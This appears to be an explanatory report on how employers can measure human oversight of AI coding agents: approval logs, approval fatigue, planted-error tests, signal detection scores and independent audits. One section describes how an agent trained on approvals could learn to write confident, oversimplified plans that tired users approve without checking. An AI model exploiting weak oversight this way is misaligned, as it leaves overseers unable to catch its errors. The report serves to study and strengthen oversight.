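| Tests run | Tests cover requirements that are easy to get wrong | The user reruns the supplied example | The user runs many tests of the billing function, none with a refund |
| Edits | The user corrects faults | The user leaves faults in place | The user only renames things, or the work had no faults |
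| Interruptions | The user stops the agent when it goes wrong | The user never stops it, whatever it does | The user stops it because it is slow |
| Reversals | The user quickly undoes harmful changes | Harmful changes stay in place | The user changed their mind about what they wanted |

The approval rate is especially hard to interpret. Suppose the users of three agents each answer 1,000 requests and reject 30.

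| | Harmful requests | Harmful requests rejected | Harmless requests rejected | Harmful requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent B | 100 | 30 | 0 | 70 |
| Agent C | 30 | 0 | 30 | 30 |

All three logs show an approval rate of 97 per cent, although Agent A's users caught every harmful request and Agent C's users caught none.

### Approvals and interruptions in Claude Code

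Users of Claude Code approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, the messages in which the agent asks to run a command or change a file, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93 per cent. The requests may have become safer, or users less attentive. The mix of users answering prompts may also have changed, because some had switched to auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in March (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). In auto mode, an automated check allows or blocks actions in place of the user.

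Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents to them, so they don't approve everything by reflex. But a plan gives people more to disagree with than a request to run a single command, and someone who rejects a plan may simply prefer another approach.

The approval rate also leaves out every action that did not trigger a prompt. Anthropic found that 62 per cent of users had either used a mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are text instructions to the operating system. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks switched off. A careful user who stops the prompts for harmless commands and keeps them for risky ones could have a lower approval rate than a careless user who gets prompts for everything.

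Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used records of Claude Code sessions to compare newer and more experienced users. In its figures, a turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% (under 50 past sessions) | Over 40% (about 750 past sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupted | 5% (about 10 past sessions) | About 9% |

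Anthropic suggests that experienced users have changed how they supervise agents. If they had simply stopped paying attention, they would probably interrupt less often. Suppose the agent tries to delete the wrong folder. A newer user who approves each step can reject the request, which the log records as a rejection. An experienced user with automatic approval may see the command and stop the agent, which the log records as an interruption. Both users noticed the same error, though the experienced user may have been too late to save the folder.

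Many experienced users don't want to approve every step. *Hedwig* (2026) reports a survey of 21 experienced users, in which 11 preferred the agent to check in at key milestones and another two only when something risky or unexpected happened. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer, Kai, who uses auto mode for all his own coding but switches back to approving by hand for work that affects other teams, so his overall record would make him look less careful than he is.

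The pattern has other possible explanations. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so some users may have taken a while to find the setting that turned the prompts off. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more input from them. People who disliked the agent may have left long before their 750th session.

Users often interrupt agents for reasons other than correcting them. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in about 32 per cent. In another 17 per cent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 per cent the user had already received enough help. Claude classified the reasons, and Anthropic could not check the classifications because its own privacy rules barred it from reading the sessions.

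These figures can't show whether experienced users are better overseers, because nobody established which of the agent's actions were wrong. Suppose experienced users set harder tasks, so the agent makes a serious error in 12 per cent of their turns but in only 5 per cent of newer users' turns. Even if every interruption caught an error, experienced users would catch at most 9 of every 12 errors despite interrupting more often, while newer users could catch all of theirs.

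A falling interruption rate is just as ambiguous. Among Anthropic staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The agent may have needed less correction, but staff may also have missed more of its remaining mistakes.

Anthropic later looked for harm by using a model to grade sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. These rates are more informative than an approval rate because they concern harm. But they cover only flagged sessions, and users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

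### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is when people stop paying close attention to what they approve because the agent asks so often. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue that the design of current agents encourages this fatigue. Users have to pursue their own goal while judging the accuracy, safety and likely consequences of each step, and the agent cannot continue until they answer.

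Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi also describe how this could make agents harder to oversee. A tired user may approve a plan because its explanation reads smoothly. If the developer counts that approval as a success and trains the agent on it, the agent may learn to write confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim. Users would then approve more plans while checking them less, and the developer could mistake the rising approval rate for progress.

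Their paper is a position paper and reports no experiment of its own. For approval fatigue, it cites Anthropic's earlier post on auto mode, a working paper, an anonymous online encyclopedia and a 2013 study of boredom among people supervising several unmanned vehicles. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity, which both make agents, called approval fatigue a core vulnerability in responses to a US government consultation. Anthropic has an interest in this view because auto mode is its alternative to approval prompts.

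Anthropic has since published stronger evidence from a coding study of 1,053 paid testers hired through a research vendor. It replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command, which only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused. Testers refused about 17 per cent of these commands when they came early in a session, but about 5 per cent when they came after 50 or more prompts.

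Approval fatigue would produce this decline, but the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been more careless than people at work. Testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been faster clickers from the start. Fatigue may not be the best word, because someone who has seen 50 harmless requests has some reason to expect the next to be harmless.

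The test also gives a rough idea of how much an approval in a log is worth. If the testers approved harmless commands as often as ordinary users approve prompts, at 97 per cent, the likelihood ratio of an approval would be:

0.97 ÷ 0.864 ≈ 1.12

An approval would therefore be only slightly more likely for a harmless command than for a dangerous one, and after 50 prompts the ratio would fall to about 1.02. A refusal would be about 4.5 times as likely for a dangerous command as for a harmless one (0.136 ÷ 0.03).

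### Do these signals reflect attention?

In *To Tab or Not to Tab*, Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) compared several log measures with a direct test of attention. They gave 55 programming students a tool that suggested one line of code at a time, which students could accept by pressing Tab. Some suggestions were deliberately wrong, such as a line that decreased a counter the student needed to increase. Each wrong suggestion served as an attention check, and students who accepted it failed that check.

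Students who accepted more suggestions with Tab tended to fail more of the checks (rank correlation 0.73). Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because a student who accepts every suggestion will fail every check and one who ignores every suggestion will pass them all without reading any. To show that frequent accepters are less discerning, researchers would also need to measure how often each student accepts good suggestions.

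How long students took to respond to a suggestion was a weaker signal. Those who took longer failed somewhat fewer checks, but the correlation was only −0.26, close to what chance could produce with 55 people. The paper's results give a slightly negative correlation between response time and task performance (−0.17), but its discussion describes a slight improvement. A long pause can mean careful thought or confusion, and an expert may need only a second to recognise a bad suggestion.

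Students who ran their code more often did slightly better on the task but tended to fail more of the attention checks. Hutchison and colleagues suggest that some students accepted suggestions quickly and relied on running the code to find mistakes. That can be a reasonable way to check, even though it looks careless when the student accepts the suggestion. On average, each student accepted and immediately edited a suggestion 17.7 times, and accepted one and left it alone 17.1 times. The two would look the same in a log that recorded only the Tab key.

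Hutchison and colleagues conclude that no single metric reliably captures critical engagement. Their experiment covered one problem in one university course and used a tool that completed single lines, so the results may not carry over to people who supervise an agent for an hour.

Researchers can also combine several signals into one index. Fan, Liu and colleagues presented an index called verification load at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction, and CHI 2026 map reviews their paper in *When Help Hurts*. Sixty people completed three Python tasks, using different interfaces to the same AI model or no AI. The index combined failed attempts, the time before the code first ran, the amount of rewriting, pauses, and switches between activities.

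AI help reduced people's workload, made them faster and improved their code. But verification load varied with the interface and statistically accounted for part of the rise in stress and fatigue from task to task. A company that recorded only speed and correctness would miss this strain. The researchers tested people mainly in a single session, so the index may give different results over months of work.

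Verification load measures the effort of checking, not whether the checking succeeds. A high score could come from a careful reviewer or from someone lost in confusing code, while a low score could mean the work was easy to verify or that nobody tried. In *Offloading Score*, Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) raise a related objection that measures of how much AI output people adopt ignore how users and tools divide the effort.

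### Checking that the log leaves out

Some of the most useful oversight happens before the agent starts. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of whom worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. They found four kinds of oversight work:

- setting limits in advance, for example by listing things the agent must never delete
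- planning the task with the agent
- watching it work
- reviewing the result

An approval log doesn't record the work of restricting what an agent can access, and it may miss much of the user's other oversight. A developer who spends an hour setting those restrictions may then have good reason to approve the agent's requests quickly.

The developers rarely watched the agent work. Most had split their tasks into small pieces that an agent could finish quickly, so they could wait and review the result. A lack of interruptions would therefore be weak evidence of how carefully they reviewed. Some also found it hard to correct an agent partway through. One preferred to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again, which could look like an abandoned task in a log.

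Users can open a file without being able to judge its contents. One developer had released a feature written in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They told the interviewer, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." A log would show a complete review, even though the developer admitted they couldn't judge Go code. Others skimmed the agent's output and explanations for anything odd, or became more confident when two agents gave similar answers.

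People can also check one part of an agent's work carefully and ignore another. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 per cent also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Some actions leave no trace in the finished code. For example, an agent may read a file of passwords and still write a function with no faults. An employer who wants to know how carefully developers check both code and actions therefore needs records of code reviews and of action approvals.

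Those answers are self-reports, with the usual weaknesses, but the respondents had little reason to exaggerate behaviour that reflects badly on them. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents or concerning practices approved actions without close review more often than those who knew of none, so being aware of the danger does not guarantee caution.

### When a measure becomes a target

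Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi propose looking for signs in the log that a user is paying less attention. Reviews may get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or take no longer when the agent's work becomes more complicated. The user may also disagree with the agent less often over time, or stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. Each pattern could have an innocent explanation, such as practice or a better agent, so it justifies a closer look but doesn't prove carelessness.

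They warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that managers could reuse the data to judge employees' performance. They also cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become less reliable once people have a reason to aim for it. For example, if an employer finds that reviewers who catch errors usually keep the changed file open for at least a minute, and then requires everyone to do so, some reviewers may leave the file open without reading it.

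| | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers who catch the error and keep the file open for a minute | 80% | 98% |
| Reviewers who miss the error and keep the file open for a minute | 30% | 90% |
| Likelihood ratio | 2.7 | 1.09 |

When a rule requires reviewers to keep a file open for at least a minute, their reviewing looks more conscientious in the log, but that minute becomes almost worthless as evidence of oversight. Some reviewers will open the file and wait, or scroll to the bottom and back. Others will follow the rule in good faith but spend the minute on the parts that are easiest to read.

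Other measures can also be faked. Reviewers can meet a rejection quota by refusing harmless requests, which also slows the agent down, and a test quota by asking the agent to write trivial tests. A measure is harder to fake if meeting it takes as much thought as doing the job. A programmer who tests the billing function with a charge and an equal refund has probably thought about refunds. That inference no longer holds once the employer puts the test on a checklist, because everyone can then copy it.

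Keeping the measures secret would mean monitoring staff covertly. It would be better not to rank or reward people by the measures at all. The employer can instead use logs to find which prompts almost nobody reads, or when in the day reviews become hurried, and then send fewer prompts or schedule breaks.

### When the user opened nothing

Logs are better evidence that someone did not check an agent's work than that they checked it well. A programmer who accepts a billing function without opening the file, running the code or asking the agent about it has no way to discover that the function ignores refunds. If the logs show this and the programmer reports a careful review, the employer has good reason to doubt the report.

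This works only if the log is fairly complete, because the programmer may have read the code in another program or on a colleague's screen. Suppose 40 per cent of reviewers catch an error. Suppose also that, for reasons like these, 2 per cent of those who catch it leave no record of opening anything, compared with 30 per cent of those who miss it.

| Log | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the reviewer caught the error |
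|---|---|---|
| No record of opening anything | 0.02 ÷ 0.30 ≈ 0.07 | Falls from 40% to about 4% |
| Record of opening something | 0.98 ÷ 0.70 = 1.4 | Rises from 40% to about 48% |

If the record shows no checking, the user almost certainly did not review the agent's work successfully, but recorded checking is only weak evidence that they did. In the coding experiment, for example, participants did some extra checking in nearly every task but still failed to resolve most of the silent errors.

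A log that shows no checks by the user doesn't rule out every kind of oversight. A user who lets an agent work only on a disposable copy of a project may have prevented serious harm without reviewing any of the agent's work. An employer assessing oversight therefore needs the agent's permission settings as well as the log.

Employers can also check users' reports of events against logs. If a programmer says they ran three tests, the employer can look up whether they did and what the tests covered. But the employer can find out whether those tests would have exposed a serious error only by using work whose errors are already known.

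## Testing overseers with planted errors

An employer can test an overseer by planting errors, which means deliberately adding faults to an agent's work to see whether the overseer catches them. The employer knows where every planted error is, so it can count the ones the overseer missed.

### Running a test

Suppose a company wants to know how well its programmers review the changes and commands that a coding agent proposes. It could run a test in five steps:

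1. Choose realistic errors. The company looks through past incidents for faults its agents have really made, such as a function that ignores refunds or a command that deletes the wrong folder.
2. Mix them with correct work. Nothing except the fault should give a planted error away, so the agent's summary has to match the altered work.
3. Record what each reviewer flags, and what they say is wrong with it.
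4. Remove the errors before they do harm. The software blocks a planted command even if the reviewer approves it.
5. Score the reviewer on the planted errors and on the correct work.

The faulty and correct work should be as similar as possible, or reviewers may flag the faulty work only because it is longer or more complicated. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), which tests AI models as overseers, deals with this by pairing each faulty run with a correct version of the same run. It also counts misses of the most harmful errors separately. This matters because a reviewer who catches nine spelling mistakes but misses one deleted database has a catch rate of 90 per cent despite missing the most serious error.

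A reviewer can also reject faulty work for a reason unrelated to the fault. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), another study of AI overseers, records a "right-reason hit" only if the overseer names the requirement that the work violated.

### Catch rates and false alarms

The score starts from two proportions:

catch rate H = planted errors flagged ÷ all planted errors

false alarm rate F = correct items flagged ÷ all correct items

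The catch rate means little without the false alarm rate. As *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out, if false alarms carry no penalty, a reviewer can catch every error by rejecting everything.

Overall accuracy, the share of all items that the reviewer judges correctly, is a poor substitute. Suppose four reviewers each judge 100 actions by an agent, ten of which are bad.

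| | Bad actions flagged (of 10) | Good actions flagged (of 90) | Accuracy | Sensitivity d′ | Criterion c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 8 | 18 | 80% | 1.68 | 0 |
| Reviewer B | 5 | 4 | 91% | 1.70 | 0.85 |
| Reviewer C | 0 | 0 | 90% | undefined | undefined |
| Reviewer D | 10 | 90 | 10% | undefined | undefined |

Reviewer C approves everything and so misses all ten bad actions, yet is more accurate than Reviewer A, who catches eight of them. When errors are rare, a reviewer can get a high accuracy score by approving every action without checking it.

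The last two columns come from signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell bad items from good ones from how willing they are to flag anything:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z(p) gives the point on a standard bell curve that has a proportion p of the curve below it. A standard bell curve has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Half of it lies below 0, so z(0.5) = 0. About 84 per cent lies below 1 and about 16 per cent below −1, so z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1.

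The theory assumes that each action makes the reviewer suspicious to some degree, and that the reviewer flags the action if the suspicion exceeds a threshold t. Suspicion follows a bell curve centred on 0 for good actions and on d′ for bad ones. The share of good actions above the threshold is F, so z(F) = −t. The share of bad actions above it is H, so z(H) = d′ − t. Subtracting z(F) from z(H) removes t and leaves d′, the distance between the centres of the two curves. The criterion c is the distance from the midpoint between the curves to the threshold, and it is positive for a reviewer who is reluctant to flag actions and negative for one who flags them readily.

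Reviewer A caught 80 per cent of the bad actions and flagged 20 per cent of the good ones, so d′ = 0.84 − (−0.84) = 1.68. Reviewer B can tell bad actions from good ones about as well as Reviewer A but flags fewer of both, and misses five bad actions instead of two. Making it quicker to reject a request, or no longer complaining when a rejection turns out to be unnecessary, might help Reviewer B more than further training in spotting errors.

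Neither measure works for Reviewers C and D, because z(0) and z(1) are infinite. A common correction, which *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses, adds 0.5 to the number of items flagged and 1 to the total. For Reviewer C this gives:

H = 0.5 ÷ 11 ≈ 0.045 and F = 0.5 ÷ 91 ≈ 0.005, so d′ ≈ 0.85

Reviewer C now appears to have some skill, only because there were fewer bad actions than good ones. Anyone who reports d′ should therefore also report H and F.

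The same arithmetic applies to real tests. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked AI ratings of teaching videos after researchers had planted errors in some of the ratings. The experts caught 44 per cent of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10 per cent of the correct ratings, which gives a d′ of about 1.1 and a c of about 0.7. Anthropic showed paid testers a dangerous command, and they refused it 13.6 per cent of the time. If they refused harmless commands 3 per cent of the time, as ordinary users do, their d′ was about 0.8 and their c about 1.5, which means they were worse than the experts at telling good from bad and much more reluctant to object.

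### Twenty planted errors are not many

Suppose a reviewer catches 16 of 20 planted errors. The 95 per cent Wilson confidence interval for the catch rate runs from about 58 to 92 per cent, so the reviewer may miss anywhere from about 8 to 42 per cent of such errors. Catching 160 of 200 would narrow the interval for the catch rate to about 74 to 85 per cent.

If a manager ranks employees on 20 planted errors each, the ranking will therefore mostly reflect luck. Even an employee who catches all 20 could have a true catch rate of about 84 per cent. Pooling a whole team's results gives a useful figure sooner, but it describes the team rather than any one member.

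A company can also use planted errors to calculate the likelihood ratio of its own users' reports, just as the silent errors in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues made it possible to calculate one for confidence ratings.

Favourable reports can even be evidence of worse oversight. In an experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, people classified samples with the help of an AI system that gave biased advice. Those who accepted more of the bad advice tended to rate the system as more helpful (correlation 0.43).

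### When AI help hides the AI's mistakes

Researchers can also measure oversight without planting errors, by using questions with known answers and looking at those an AI model gets wrong. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) did this in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* with 416 people recruited online, who made 35,613 judgements. Sampura Research and the University of California, Berkeley led the project, and the other authors include one from Stanford and one from the UK AI Security Institute.

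The 3,957 questions came from eight datasets. Some asked whether a household robot should refuse a task or whether a message from an AI assistant was deceptive, and others tested facts or reasoning. Three people answered each question in each of three conditions, and their most common answer counted as the human answer. In one condition, people had no help. In another, they saw up to three candidate answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, in random order and each with a short rationale. In the third, Google's Gemini 3 Flash split the question into smaller ones and filled in the answers it was confident about.

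Sonnet's candidate answers barely changed people's overall accuracy, but they changed which questions people got right.

| Questions | Human accuracy without AI help | Human accuracy with Sonnet's candidate answers |
|---|---|---|
| All | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Those Sonnet got right by itself | about 76% | about 84% |
| Those Sonnet got wrong by itself | 36.7% | 20.6% |

Sonnet answered 65.3 per cent of the questions correctly by itself. People gained about 7.3 points on those questions and lost 16.1 on the rest:

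(0.653 × 7.3) − (0.347 × 16.1) ≈ −0.8

The gains and losses almost cancelled out. Sonnet gave roughly 1,370 wrong answers. People got about 500 of these right without help, but only about 280 with help. Gemini's method produced the same pattern. Overall accuracy rose to 64.5 per cent, but accuracy on the questions that Gemini got wrong by itself fell from 36.2 to 21.8 per cent. People who used this method also reported higher confidence.

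The figures of 36.7 and 20.6 per cent are the shares of the model's mistakes that a human vote would have corrected. They are not quite catch rates, because people without help never saw Sonnet's answer and so had nothing to flag. The robot tasks come closer to ordinary oversight, because refusing an unsafe plan amounts to flagging it. On detailed unsafe plans, people made the right decision 89.7 per cent of the time without help, 81.2 per cent with Sonnet's candidates and 84.9 per cent with Gemini's subtasks. With help, they also wrongly refused fewer safe plans. Together, these changes look at least partly like a change of criterion, with people less willing to refuse any plan.

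People can choose a wrong answer even when the right one is in front of them. In one example, an AI assistant answered a question about a user's risk of an eating disorder in a way that assumed the user was male, then said it had no information about the user's gender. All three people without help correctly called the second message deceptive. Sonnet offered the right answer and a wrong one, with a rationale for each, and two of the three people who saw them chose the wrong one. Across the deception questions where Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another of its candidate answers was right, people who picked one of the candidates chose the right one only 11 per cent of the time.

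Shi and colleagues collected the three conditions in separate rounds and have no record of assigning people at random, so differences between the groups of people may explain some of the gap. The effect also varied by subject. Sonnet's candidates cut accuracy by 26.3 points on one set of factual questions, where the assistant could not search the web. On questions about bias, both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points.

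*Toward Human AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* reports similar evidence. AI suggestions raised people's accuracy from 28.4 to 38.3 per cent, mainly because people adopted correct suggestions, not because they overrode wrong ones. The kind of help seems to matter. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) found that people checking facts relied on the AI more appropriately when they saw the evidence it had found without its verdict.

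A company that tests a new review tool only on overall accuracy, or only on users' confidence, could adopt one that makes people worse at correcting the AI. It needs a separate score for the cases where the AI is wrong.

### Teachers and an unfair grade

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a deliberately wrong grade of 5 out of 10, which they attributed at random to either a colleague or an AI system. Some teachers saw work that deserved an 8, so the grade was too harsh, while the others saw work that deserved a 2, so it was too lenient. A list marked each of the student's five answers as right or wrong, so teachers could work out the fair grade by counting.

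Teachers then gave their own grade, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair grade. A teacher who kept the 5 would be off by 3 points.

| Grade of 5 out of 10 | Average distance from the fair grade, "colleague" | Average distance from the fair grade, "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.39 | 1.59 |
| Too lenient | 1.94 | 1.82 |

When the grade was too harsh, teachers ended up further from the fair grade if they thought an AI had given it. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the researchers put the gap at 0.30 points, or 22 per cent of 1.39. The unadjusted averages differed by about 14 per cent. The label made no statistically detectable difference when the grade was too lenient.

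Press accounts of this result conflict. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* reports that teachers corrected harsh AI grades less, while Parker (2026), in *Humans Monitoring AI*, reports that they corrected them more. The paper supports Monash. The 22 per cent refers to the remaining distance from the fair grade, not to a drop in the number of teachers who made a correction. A larger figure therefore means a smaller correction, and Parker appears to have read it the other way round.

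Monash also highlights that younger, more educated and more technologically confident teachers deferred most to the harsh AI grade. The paper presents this finding more cautiously, because the estimates for some of these groups overlap with those for other teachers. If the pattern is real, it is another reason not to let people certify their own skill with AI.

Every teacher saw a wrong grade, so the experiment can't measure false alarms, such as how often teachers would have changed a fair grade because they distrusted whoever gave it. Although the task was artificially easy, teachers left a substantial part of the error uncorrected, regardless of who they thought had made it.

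### Fake weapons in real luggage

Airports have used planted errors for years. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Threat Image Projection, which many countries require. It inserts a false image of a gun or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. A screener who spots the threat learns immediately that it was a test. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take extra training.

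Without planted threats, an airport could wait years to learn whether a screener would notice a real one, because real threats are so rare. People are also more likely to miss threats when they are rare. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search for targets in a simulated baggage check. People missed 7 per cent of the targets when half the bags contained one, but 30 per cent when only 1 per cent of bags did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. An airport that tested its screeners with targets in half the bags would therefore expect them to miss seven of every 100 real threats, but they might miss 30 if only one bag in 100 contained a threat.

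Experts also miss more when targets are rare. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that specialists missed 30 per cent of cancers during their normal work, where cancer is rare, and 12 per cent of the same cancers in a set of images where it was common. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players of a mobile game about airport screening spotted 92 per cent of the items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. However, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rare targets, possibly because its task was easy.

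Part of the explanation is a shift in the criterion. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that when targets are rare, people say "nothing there" more quickly, and both their catch rate and their false alarm rate fall. If one action in 100 is bad, a reviewer with Reviewer A's catch rate of 80 per cent and false alarm rate of 20 per cent will be wrong about 96 per cent of the actions they flag, so most people would start flagging less.

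A user who approves hundreds of an agent's harmless requests is in a similar position, although reading code differs from searching a picture. If errors are much rarer at work, programmers may well catch a smaller share of them than in the coding experiment, where one task in three contained a silent error.

People miss more errors when errors are rare, and planted errors can counteract this by making errors more common. Becker's group of psychologists at Michigan State University had students look for a letter T or O among similar shapes, and mixed in extra trials that always contained one of the two letters. In one experiment with 32 students, the extra trials raised the share of targets that students found in the other trials from 68.0 to 75.6 per cent, with no significant change in false alarms.

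The benefit did not carry over to other targets. If the extra trials contained only one of the two letters, students got no better at finding the other. Eye tracking suggested that students were looking first at shapes that resembled the letter they had seen most, rather than searching more thoroughly. A company that plants only deleted folders may therefore make its staff better at noticing deleted folders but not leaked passwords.

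Other attempts have had mixed results. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that in an earlier experiment, bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find rare targets but also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases into simulated breast screening did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each image.

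### Objections to planting errors

Planted errors may be easier to catch than real ones. A company can plant only errors that someone has thought of, and its reviewers are likely to miss the ones that nobody there has thought of. The agent may also explain a real error in a way that makes it look sensible. Basing planted errors on past incidents helps, but it leaves out incidents that nobody noticed. Catch rates can also differ greatly between errors, as they did in the coding experiment, so a company should report a separate rate for each kind of error. It should also compare the results with errors that arise naturally in its own work.

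The second reason a catch rate from planted errors is probably too high is that people who know about the tests pay more attention. The extra attention improves oversight, but it makes the catch rate weaker evidence of what would happen if the testing stopped. The company can reduce this distortion by planting errors rarely, but results then take longer. At one planted error in 500 requests, a reviewer has to answer 10,000 requests to see 20 planted errors. A team of 50 could reach that total with 200 requests each. The company can also test different teams at different rates and see whether the catch rate falls as planted errors become rarer.

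Tests can also damage trust, because employees may feel that their employer is trying to trick them. Those who know that some errors are fake may start to assume that a real one is probably a test. They may also waste time investigating and reporting planted errors. It seems fairer to tell staff in advance that there will be tests, but not when, and to reveal each one as soon as they have responded, even if they missed it. Punishing individuals for their results would be hard to justify with only 20 planted errors per person, and would give people a reason to flag everything. The company would learn more by asking why most of the team approved the same bad command.

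The most serious objection is that a planted error could do real damage. A false gun in an X-ray image is harmless because it exists only on the screen, but a faulty function planted in a company's billing system can do as much harm as an accidental one. An agent may also build on the planted error, so that removing it no longer removes all its effects. The safest tests, like the airport's, use errors that can't take effect. The reviewer sees a dangerous command that the software cannot run, or reviews a faulty change in a separate copy of the project that never reaches customers. The agent waits until the test is over, and someone other than the person who planted the errors checks that they have all been removed. If a company can't guarantee these safeguards for some kinds of error, it should test those in an exercise away from live work and accept that reviewers will know they are being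 tested.

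## Checking real work for errors the user missed

To find the kinds of errors nobody thought to plant, a company has to check work that users have already accepted. Nobody knows in advance how many errors that work contains or where they are, so the company needs a second check that does not depend on the user's.

### Auditing a random sample

In an independent audit, the company draws a random sample of the work its users accepted, such as 200 functions from last month. An auditor compares each function with what the user asked for, without seeing the user's verdict or rating. This matters because an auditor may check less carefully after learning that a respected colleague approved a function, or more carefully after learning that a customer complained.

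If the auditor finds errors in 10 of the 200 functions, users accepted about 5 faulty functions per 100, with a 95 per cent Wilson interval from 2.7 to 9.0. The interval matters because another sample of 200 could easily contain 6 or 14 faulty functions, even if the users had been just as careful.

This rate describes what reaches customers, but it depends on the agent as well as the user. *Auditing the Judge*, a paper on AI systems that grade other AI systems, derives a formula that also fits human review (*Auditing the Judge* (2026)):

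error rate in accepted work = e(1 − H) ÷ (1 − b)

Here e is the agent's error rate, H is the user's catch rate and b is the share of all work the user sends back. Suppose two users never send back correct work.

| | Agent's error rate | Catch rate | Work sent back | Errors per 100 accepted items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User A | 10% | 60% | 6% | 4.3 |
| User B | 40% | 90% | 36% | 6.3 |

User B catches a much larger share of the agent's errors but accepts more errors per 100 items, because the agent often gets User B's tasks wrong. To measure the catch rate, the auditor also has to check the agent's original versions, including those the user corrected or sent back.

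*For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes from speech, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. An audit of the final notes alone would have found the remaining errors but missed the much larger number that reviewers had removed. The paper also warns that omissions may be especially hard to spot, because the reader has to notice that something is missing. The billing function's missing refunds are one such omission.

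### Why complaints make a bad sample

Auditing only the work that led to a complaint or incident is cheaper, but it leaves out every error that nobody noticed or reported, and there can be many. For *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) identified cases of harm to patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people, and asked hospitals whether their own systems had recorded them. The hospitals had missed half of the cases.

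Investigators reviewed 770 patients discharged in October 2018, and hospitals answered questions about 266 harm events. Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025) reports that 49 per cent of the events were missing from hospitals' systems and that it was unclear whether another 16 per cent had been recorded. An earlier report, HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, estimated that incident reports captured 14 per cent of harm events.

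Staff said they had seen what happened in 46 per cent of the missed events but had not regarded it as harm, according to Open Minds' *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half Of Patient Harm Events Among Medicare Beneficiaries*. A better complaints form would not capture those events unless it also changed what staff regarded as harm.

### Estimating what both reviewers missed

The auditor will miss errors too. *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) cites a literature review which found that software inspections catch only 57 per cent of defects on average. But if the user and the auditor check the same work separately, the overlap between their findings gives an estimate of how many errors neither found.

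Biologists developed this method, called capture–recapture, to count animals. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back. If half the fish in a second catch have marks, the first catch probably contained about half the fish in the lake. Software engineers have used the method since 1992 to estimate how many faults remain after an inspection, according to *Capture recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*. If the user finds n₁ errors, the auditor finds n₂, and m are on both lists, then:

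total errors ≈ n₁n₂ ÷ m

If the user finds 12 errors in an agent's work and the auditor finds 15, with nine in common, the estimated total is (12 × 15) ÷ 9 = 20 errors.

| | Auditor found it | Auditor missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| User found it | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| User missed it | 6 | about 2 | about 8 |
| Total | 15 | about 5 | about 20 |

Together they found 18 errors, which leaves about two that neither found. The user's catch rate is 12 out of 20, or 60 per cent. This equals the share of the auditor's errors that the user also found (9 out of 15), because the formula is based on the assumption that the user is equally good at finding errors the auditor found and errors the auditor missed.

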